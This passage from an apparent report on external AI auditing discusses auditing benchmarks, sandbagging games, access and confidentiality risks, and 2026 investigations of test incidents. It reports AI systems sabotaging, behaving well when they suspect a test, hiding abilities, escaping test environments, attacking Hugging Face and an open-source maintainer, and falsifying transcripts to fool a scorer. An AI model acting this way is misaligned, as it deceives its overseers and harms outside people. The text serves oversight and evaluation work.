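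The benchmark AuditBench is the strongest challenge to the 2024 argument. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They gave an AI investigator one extra tool at a time and allowed it ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. In each, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and put them to the target in an unusual way, for instance by dictating the first words of its reply.

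Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse overall than these three, partly because the investigator often failed to use what it found. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but reduced it by about 4 points on models with stronger training against confession. In the case of a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected results, an interpretability tool pointed to programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

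Deeper access is therefore of little use to an auditor who cannot interpret what it provides, and some of it may be a distraction. This qualifies the argument of Casper and colleagues but doesn't overturn it. The AuditBench investigator had no access to training data, which had been so useful in the hidden-objective game. The best black-box tools also need an interface that lets the tester write the start of the model's reply or drop the chat format altogether. Consumer apps allow neither, so a charity that types questions into a public chatbot cannot use these tools. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

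### When the auditor sees a distorted picture

In all of these games, the auditors could be sure that they were examining the right model, but a real auditor has to consider whether the evidence is genuine. Vadlamani and colleagues mention two precedents from other industries: the 1990s dispute over Sun Microsystems' results on CaffeineMark, a software benchmark, and the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced cars' emissions when it detected an official test.

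A developer who knows the test questions can arrange better answers to them. Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that this could leave the underlying flaw in place. The swapped answers in the study by Goyal and colleagues are an example. The hidden layers helped in that case because they still carried signs of the input the model had really processed. A determined developer might falsify the hidden layers too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a yes to a no, but say an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to notice it. A simpler precaution is to keep the questions secret and send some of them through ordinary customer accounts, which requires no special access.

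An auditor may also receive a different version of the model from the one the public uses. This can happen unintentionally if the developer updates its product during the audit. White-box access does not solve the problem, because an auditor can study every weight of a model without learning that the public uses a different one. A better check is to put the same questions to the audited model and the public product and compare the answers. The earlier formula also applies here. If the two versions refuse 50 and 45 percent of requests, the auditor needs about 1,600 requests to each for a good chance of noticing the difference. Release records and interviews with staff can also help establish which version is in use, although the auditor must then trust the developer's records to be honest. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to the version they tested after the developer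 replaces it, so that others can repeat the work.

The third possibility is that the model itself behaves differently when it recognises a test. This can happen even when the developer is honest and the auditor has the right model and secret questions. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude for a blind audit, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. In one test conversation, a fictional employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without permission. In its private chain of thought, the saboteur considered whether the situation was a test and noted that refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later, and then it refused. An auditor without access to that reasoning would have seen only the refusal and marked it as good behaviour.

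A researcher working with an automated auditing agent correctly classified all five models within two hours, using about 2,100 test conversations. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent usually detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but this evidence got lost in the overall summary, and the researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An audit may therefore also run short of skilled human time. This case was fairly easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues did not study models that detect a test and behave well throughout it, which they left to future work.

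Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set the harder problem of detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals an ability during a test. This could lead an auditor to pass a dangerous model as harmless. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and using probes on the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly: it missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three of the models that were not sandbagging.

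Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like real mistakes. The probes did better and correctly identified one of the sandbagging models. But the first team had given the models that weren't sandbagging strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, and these caused false positives.

The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correctly answered test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance. But the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because training also improved some innocent models. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure what a model can do. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is dangerous can then measure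 its restored abilities without first proving that it was hiding them. The method might not work as well on a model that came to underperform by itself, since Taylor and colleagues caution that artificial sandbaggers like these may be easier to restore.

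## Security and confidentiality risks of giving outsiders access

Auditors in those experiments benefited from searching a model's training data and from training the model further, but developers are especially reluctant to allow either. They worry that rivals will copy the model, that someone will steal its weights, and that testers will expose personal data, trade secrets or dangerous knowledge. For each worry, it helps to ask whether a paying customer could cause the same loss without an audit.

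### What could leak

| Access | What an outsider could take | Could a customer take it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Enough answers to train an imitation; pieces of memorised training text | Yes |
| Grey-box | Facts about the model's internal structure; its private reasoning | Only if the public product shows probabilities or chains of thought |
| White-box | The model itself, if the tester can copy the weights | Only if the developer has published them |
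| Outside-the-box | Training methods, personal data, details of safeguards | Mostly not |

Anyone who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. Goyal and colleagues point out that ordinary API access already makes this possible. An auditor is less likely to do it than an anonymous customer, because the developer knows who the auditor is and can forbid distillation by contract. But the risk grows if the developer lifts its usual query limits, since a few hundred thousand answers are useful for copying a model as well as for statistical analysis.

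Two other leaks through public products cost little and required no auditor's privileges. Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models through the public API for less than $20. Nasr and colleagues, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and obtained more than 10,000 passages that the model had memorised word for word, some with personal details.

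The attack on the final layer used information about output probabilities. Auditors also want this information because it lets them measure a model's average behaviour with fewer repeated queries. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, suggest that legal agreements could control the risk of extraction, and that developers might learn to detect the regular query patterns of an attempt.

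Theft of the weights is much more serious, because whoever has them can run the model without its safeguards and the developer can't take them back. Customers who buy access to a model don't receive its weights, so this risk does depend on what auditors are given. In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a copy on the forum 4chan. The leak is a good reason not to hand out copies, but it is much weaker evidence against letting auditors run their computations on the developer's own servers, as Casper and colleagues propose.

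Training records contain trade secrets. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival that learned even a few months' worth of improvements could save a lot of money. Training sets may also include users' private data, which EU data-protection law may stop a developer from passing on. Bucknall and colleagues also mention a less respectable motive for keeping training data secret, which is that secrecy can shield a developer from copyright claims, and this is as much a reason for an audit as an objection to one.

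Dangerous information can leak from developers to testers and from testers to developers. Testers often want a version of the model without safeguards so they can measure the most it can do, but a malicious tester could use that version to plan a biological or cyber attack. Details of the safeguards could also help people bypass them in the public product. Testers' questions about weapons or hacking may themselves be sensitive, and a tester who sends them through the developer's API has to trust the developer not to keep them.

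Distillation and data extraction are poor reasons to refuse an auditor the access that customers have. The objections to sharing weights, internal records and models without safeguards are much stronger, although many of the developer's own employees already work with these. A few vetted outsiders add to the existing risk, perhaps by more than the same number of new employees would, because they take what they learn back to another organisation. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a badly designed legal requirement could give evaluators so much power over developers that it would seriously weaken model security.

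### Tests that cause harm

A test can also affect people who have no part in it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

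In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of that.

AISI found several causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but the model also broke the limits in some runs where it had what it needed. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

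Clearer information might not have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools. They added to the model's summary of its earlier work up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even where it said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in this experiment often showed this inconsistency.

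The researchers then added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A tester would normally put this instruction in the main instructions, where it might work better. But a failure rate near 3 in 25 is far too high for a test connected to the internet, so testers need barriers that work regardless of what the model does.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how the institute designs them. By the start of October, AISI was ready to resume most of its testing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

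Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude reached real systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. Fortune (2026) reported in July that in one incident, Claude published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ended up on 15 real systems. None of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions before hearing about them.

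Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later safeguard, a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a human. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's new monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Blocking an action before it takes effect is safer, given what happened with a package that was online for an hour.

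In October Anthropic reported more unintended actions by Claude, this time on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension protects outsiders but makes the tests somewhat less realistic. Real attackers can use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them.

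Such accidents also happen in companies' internal tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests, and the main conditions were much the same in each case: a capable agent, disabled filters and a route to the internet. A charity that types election questions into a public chatbot does not run this risk. But the misunderstanding at Anthropic points to a danger in dividing the work between organisations, since each may assume that the other has closed the internet connection.

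### Choosing the people and the place

The simplest remedy is to vet testers and bind them by contract. This keeps out strangers and gives the developer someone to hold responsible for a leak. It does little to prevent accidents, and even AISI, a government institute and one of the most trusted testers, has had one. Vetting by the developer also reduces independence somewhat, because the developer can turn away its critics. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could approve evaluators instead.

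Not every tester needs full access. When AISI and Anthropic investigated the July incident, they agreed that a few researchers from both organisations could read the full transcripts, while a larger group received versions without the sensitive information. AISI also arranged to give METR the transcripts for a separate review. Tiered access limits how many people could leak something, but the larger group has to trust that nobody removed anything important.

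For very sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues would let part of the audit team read it on the developer's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. This keeps the documents and weights in the building, but it also makes it easier for the developer to watch the auditors and prevents their colleagues elsewhere from checking their work. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, add that long legal agreements and secure rooms are hard to provide at scale.

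Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. An auditor would then need to check that the summary had left nothing out, which is difficult without the original.

### Restricted research interfaces

A developer can also keep its data on its own server and let researchers send programs to it. Beers and Toner describe a pilot in 2023 at Dailymotion, a French video platform. It used software from OpenMined, a non-profit, and was part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil-society groups against extremist content online. The pilot went as follows:

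1. Dailymotion uploaded data about its videos, including how strongly its algorithm recommended each one, to a secure server.
2. It gave the researchers mock data on which to develop their program.
3. The researchers proposed a question, whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their program with an explanation.
4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the program run on the real data.
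5. The researchers received the results without seeing the data.

They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The arrangement protected the data and avoided much of the usual legal review. But Dailymotion chose what to upload and could have refused the question, so a finding in its favour is only as reliable as the data it supplied.

Results can also reveal private data. Suppose an interface reports only averages. A researcher who obtains the average age of 100 users (A) and of the same group without one person (B) can calculate that person's age as 100A − 99B. *Differential privacy*, one of the techniques OpenMined uses, prevents this by adding random noise to the results, so that no single person's record can change them much. The noise makes the results less precise, especially for small groups, which are often the ones an auditor of discrimination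 cares about.

### Hiding the model and the test from each other

Dailymotion read the researchers' program before running it. Such a review is a problem when the test must stay secret. Testing through the developer's API also reveals the questions to the developer, and the tester can't verify a promise not to store them. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning, used only a "semi-private" set of questions on OpenAI's o3 model and withheld their fully private set.

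Bucknall and colleagues call this a *mutual privacy problem* and define it with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E and R_M be the corresponding sets for what the evaluator wants to hide and what the owner needs to know. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

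P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

A model's owner may want to keep its weights private when an outside evaluator needs access to them. The evaluator may also want to keep its own activities private, but the owner wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits.

Some would reply that testers should not hide their methods from the developer. After an early evaluation by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but argue that more access and information would give evaluators many of the same benefits. The evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but that seems acceptable if it keeps them independent.

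A *secure enclave* can hide each side's material from the other. It is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to look into. A typical test has four steps:

1. The developer and the tester approve the program that will run the test.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the hardware signs a certificate identifying it.
3. Both sides check the certificate. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the tester does the same with the questions.
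4. The enclave runs the test and releases only what the two sides have agreed to share.

AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined have tested such an arrangement. Beers and Toner report that the test took less than two hours once the model and questions were in place. It used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and questions from a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing a real secret. Anthropic could read the program that put the questions to the model, but not the questions. Bucknall and colleagues add that the evaluators could see the model's architecture and that the trial covered only a fixed set of questions.

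The GPT-2 trial that Beers and Toner discuss shows that a company and a government body can agree on a test and enforce its terms by technical means. But the trial is too limited to support their conclusion that developers can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. They also say that the largest models will require significant engineering work.

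Estimates of the overhead of running AI models in secure enclaves vary widely. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a slow and expensive prototype that ran on ordinary processors, and predicts that a version on suitable AI chips would probably still have an overhead of about five times. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead on Nvidia's protected chips at under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. But *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to fine-tune or use a large model entirely inside an enclave, because of limits on memory and speed.

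Pessimism about these risks seems excessive for tests that only put questions to a model. Microsoft already offers a service that, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and lets anyone verify which versions of the model and its instructions Microsoft has approved. If a public product offered the same check, auditors could confirm that the model they had tested was the one customers were using. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, would remove the need to trust the protected machine, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* rejects existing versions as far too slow for everyday use.

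Both sides must also trust the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that designers have accepted weaker protection against physical attacks in exchange for speed. This matters a good deal if the enclave is in the developer's own building, because the developer would have physical access to the machine that is meant to hide the tester's questions from it. Running the same audit on several makers' hardware lets each side choose which certificate to trust, but *Attestable Audits* warns that a single broken enclave could then leak the data.

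Greater secrecy can also make a test less informative. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would reveal only the final result to each side. But an auditor who saw only average scores, and not the conversations, would have missed two of the three saboteurs in the blind audit by Treutlein and colleagues. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who could see the whole process and pass on the relevant information. The intermediary could read the conversations without showing the test to the developer, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to agree on someone they trust.

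## Audits and investigations carried out by agreement with the developer

Without a neutral intermediary, a developer and its assessor have to agree between themselves on what the assessor may see and publish. Brundage and colleagues report that these agreements are typically one-off contracts. An assessor who wants to see confidential material has little choice but to agree to terms the developer will accept.

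### From the choice of assessor to publication

Most engagements go through the stages below, and the developer has some influence at every one.

| Stage | What happens | How the developer can shape the result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | The developer approaches an assessor or accepts an offer from one | It can pick an assessor it expects to be friendly, or one without the right expertise |
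| Scope | The two sides agree on the models, dates and questions to cover | It can keep awkward topics out |
| Access agreement | A contract sets out what the assessor may see and what it must keep secret | It can withhold a model, or select the records it hands over |
| Testing window | The assessor runs tests, reads documents and interviews staff | It can set a short deadline |
| Review of the draft | The developer looks for factual errors | It can press for milder wording |
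| Redaction | The developer removes confidential information | It can remove the evidence behind an unwelcome conclusion |
| Publication | The assessor publishes a full report, a summary or nothing | Under some contracts it can delay or forbid publication |

Most of these powers have a legitimate use. A developer often knows better than an outside investigator what a log entry means, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, as long as this gives them no undue influence over the conclusions. But someone who reads only the finished report cannot tell whether the developer corrected an error or had a criticism softened.

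The developer's influence is hardest to see in the early stages, when the two sides may agree to leave some questions out. Readers can often see where a report has been redacted, but they can't tell that a question was left out unless the assessor mentions it. A list of excluded topics is among the most useful things an assessor can publish, and it need not reveal trade secrets.

The developer may be able to block the finished report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR and to redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing its comments but kept all their conclusions.

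A developer's right to veto publication makes published reviews harder to interpret even if it is never used, because readers may not know whether the developer has used it. If a developer commissioned ten reviews and vetoed the three most critical, the public would see seven fairly favourable ones and might never learn of the others.

### The scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding arrangement. They define a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, including the company's own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. Both tasks require deep but secure access to non-public information.

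The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as a cyberattack using the model; unintended behaviour by the system; theft of models or data; and social effects, such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues worry about auditors who test one component and draw conclusions that go beyond it. A model could pass every test of its answers while the company guarded its weights poorly or ran a more dangerous model internally.

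The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) tell readers how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can cover | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed as the baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
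| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions about the company's honesty | The company's relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The same, without having to trust the company | Not yet feasible |

The evidence might include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. An auditor would need more of this evidence for a broader audit or a higher level.

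Suppose a company claims that none of its AI agents can copy the weights of its newest model. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the company's description of its controls and test the main one. At AAL-2, the auditor would also want to see access logs, question the engineers who maintain the controls and look for other routes to the weights. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out that the company had forged the logs or kept a second copy elsewhere. Interviews cannot rule this out, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to make the top two levels possible.

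They also want to reduce the developer's control over the early stages. Auditors would choose their own measures and could change the scope if they found something unexpected. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Several organisations could work together where none had enough expertise alone. Each report would state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

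Current practice falls short of this. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they depended on what Anthropic had chosen to write down. Tests before a release can also be short. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would hardly be enough to study how a company trains its models or decides to release them, even if it opened all its records. When a developer credits outside experts without naming them, readers can't check their qualifications or business ties.

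A more basic objection is that auditors may have little to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports a role for outside evaluators but thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark.

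The objection is strong against any audit that concludes a model is safe, but weaker against an audit of whether a company restricts access to its weights as it says it does. Cotra concludes that the evidence about risk should be public so that more people can help interpret it. So far, developers have been much more willing to show evidence to a few outsiders than to let them publish it.

### METR's pilot with four developers

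METR's exercise in February and March 2026 was unusual because four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their internal models and some of their records on similar terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR described the result as the first industry-wide assessment of the risk from misaligned agents that companies use internally.

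METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company could then approve or refuse the release of specific non-public evidence, but had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR could therefore draw its own conclusions but could not always publish the evidence for them.

These terms did allow unflattering facts to be published. The Decoder counts 44 incidents in the report in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of a test environment, inventing results or hiding what they had done. A company unwilling to have such incidents published would probably not have agreed to take part.

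The right to drop out silently is more troubling than the right to withhold evidence, because readers know which four companies stayed to the end but not whether a fifth joined and left after reading its private report. METR could have let companies leave at any time but reserved the right to say that they had left. Fewer companies might then have joined, and METR had no power to make them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

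The Decoder reports that after the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face traced about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI then announced that it would work with METR on an outside assessment.

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and arrived that evening for a two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. In their report, they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, but they took no payment from the company.

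OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Within it, the team could address seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what did OpenAI use them for?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did this change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their misbehaviour?

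The first six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Generalizing from these was risky, because agents that behaved differently might not have matched the search. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a second set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first, from agents that had used the agents' main communication channel.

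The investigators then tested how complete their data was by picking 100 messages at random from that channel and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity there. An assessor who has to accept data from a developer can often run a similar check if it has a second source to compare.

### What the investigators found

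In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a target program and must use a particular vulnerability to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's makers estimate that this is impossible for about 30 to 40 percent of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a software store that OpenAI's agents shared.

About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the targets. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they organised large projects to deceive it. About 700 agents later attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

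OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

Some agents also learned to falsify their records, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found clear signs of this in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all in small and obvious trials, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice.

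The investigation corrected the earlier impression that the agents had attacked Hugging Face simply to steal answers. Restricting access to the answers would therefore not have removed their main motive. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls relying on more secure test environments alone a "losing battle", since agents with the same motives will soon be more capable.

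OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on the team's work. The investigators did not see it in advance and had no mandate to check it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) judges that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and showed little self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture, while the outside report revealed far more. The contrast is a good argument for bringing in outsiders, although the outside investigation did not cover the company's decisions either, because the agreement excluded them.

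### What the terms prevented them from establishing

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased model that OpenAI calls HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators could not run it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers had no access either.

The team at OpenAI could not recreate the situation and change one thing at a time, which is the most direct way to find out what caused HPIM's behaviour. AISI and Anthropic could do this when they investigated Mythos 5. They replayed its attack with clearer evidence that the victim was real, and found that this did not stop it. The team at OpenAI could not, for instance, replay HPIM's attack with only solvable tasks, or with a plain statement that nobody would read the transcripts. It could therefore describe how HPIM had reasoned,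 but not what HPIM would have done under different conditions.

The chosen dates also excluded earlier and later activity. According to OpenAI, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of the company's own infrastructure after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended and whether the planned repairs were adequate. Readers therefore can't tell from the report whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

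Redaction weakened the public report less than the limits on scope did. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details about how it trained and used HPIM. The investigators state that, apart from cases noted in the text, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

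The team had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for people to read, so the team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could.

The investigators caught several mistakes by their analysis agents. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis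 agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Cotra told Axios that the team did not believe the model had deceived it but could not confirm this. A rival company's model would have had less in common with the agents under investigation, but OpenAI would have had to show that company its confidential transcripts. An open-weight model run on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided this problem, though it might have been worse at the analysis. With several months, the team could have read far more of the evidence itself.

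### Was the investigation independent?

Critics objected that OpenAI had too much control for anyone to call the result independent. OpenAI had set the dates, agreed to the questions, supplied the data and computing power, and kept the right to redact. It could also decline to invite the same people next time. Some critics wanted outside investigators to have access and editorial freedom like that of US transport accident investigators, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not grant it voluntarily. One argued that the team should have withdrawn once it was clear that the agents' collaboration had begun before the main period under study.

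The investigators concede that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after a serious incident. These considerations affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places in response to OpenAI's comments. They still stand by their main claims, and say that OpenAI was forthcoming and gave them more data when they asked.

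Adan and colleagues expect independent evaluators to be able to repeat and continue their tests, and the investigation falls well short of that standard. The team chose its own methods of analysis and reached its own conclusions, but it could not go back to the evidence whenever it liked, so the critics seem right about the terms.

The findings may still be reliable. The report was unflattering to OpenAI, describing hundreds of its agents attacking another business and reasoning about how to fool the company's own scorer. The report's omissions are a more serious worry. The team had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response to early warnings, which reflect more directly on the company's managers than the agents' reasoning does.

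Withdrawing would have made the investigators' objection to these terms clearer, but the public would then have had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account. Staying and publishing a long description of the limits was probably the better choice for a first investigation of this kind, though it would be harder to defend if the same terms became routine.

### What a full root-cause investigation would need

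In July, before its staff went to OpenAI, METR described a much more thorough investigation. In METR's view, independent researchers should lead such an investigation or at least review it in depth. The requirements, as The Decoder reports them, go far beyond what the team had in August.

| What METR asks for | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not HPIM |
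| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps, and no timestamps for individual actions |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| AI-assisted searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Causes in training were out of scope |
| Ideally, ablation tests | Causes in training were out of scope |
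| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises |

In an ablation test, investigators remove part of the training data, train the model again and check whether its behaviour has changed. If they suspect that a model learned to cheat from a batch of impossible programming tasks, they can train a version without that batch. Much less cheating would strongly support their suspicion, while the same amount would mean they have to look for another cause. Transcripts of the incident alone could not establish the cause, because they may not show where the model learned to cheat.

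Such tests are expensive for the largest models, and the developer would have to reveal much about its training methods. Investigators could do some of the work on smaller models, but these might behave differently. Searching the training data would cost less and could at least show how often a model was given impossible tasks and rewarded for cheating on them.

### Embedded evaluators

A longer stay inside the company deals with some of these problems. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic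 but no payment, which removes one possible source of pressure, but it still needs Anthropic's goodwill.

In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the new arrangement as giving METR the same level of access as employees. This description may overstate METR's access in this case. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during the assessment.

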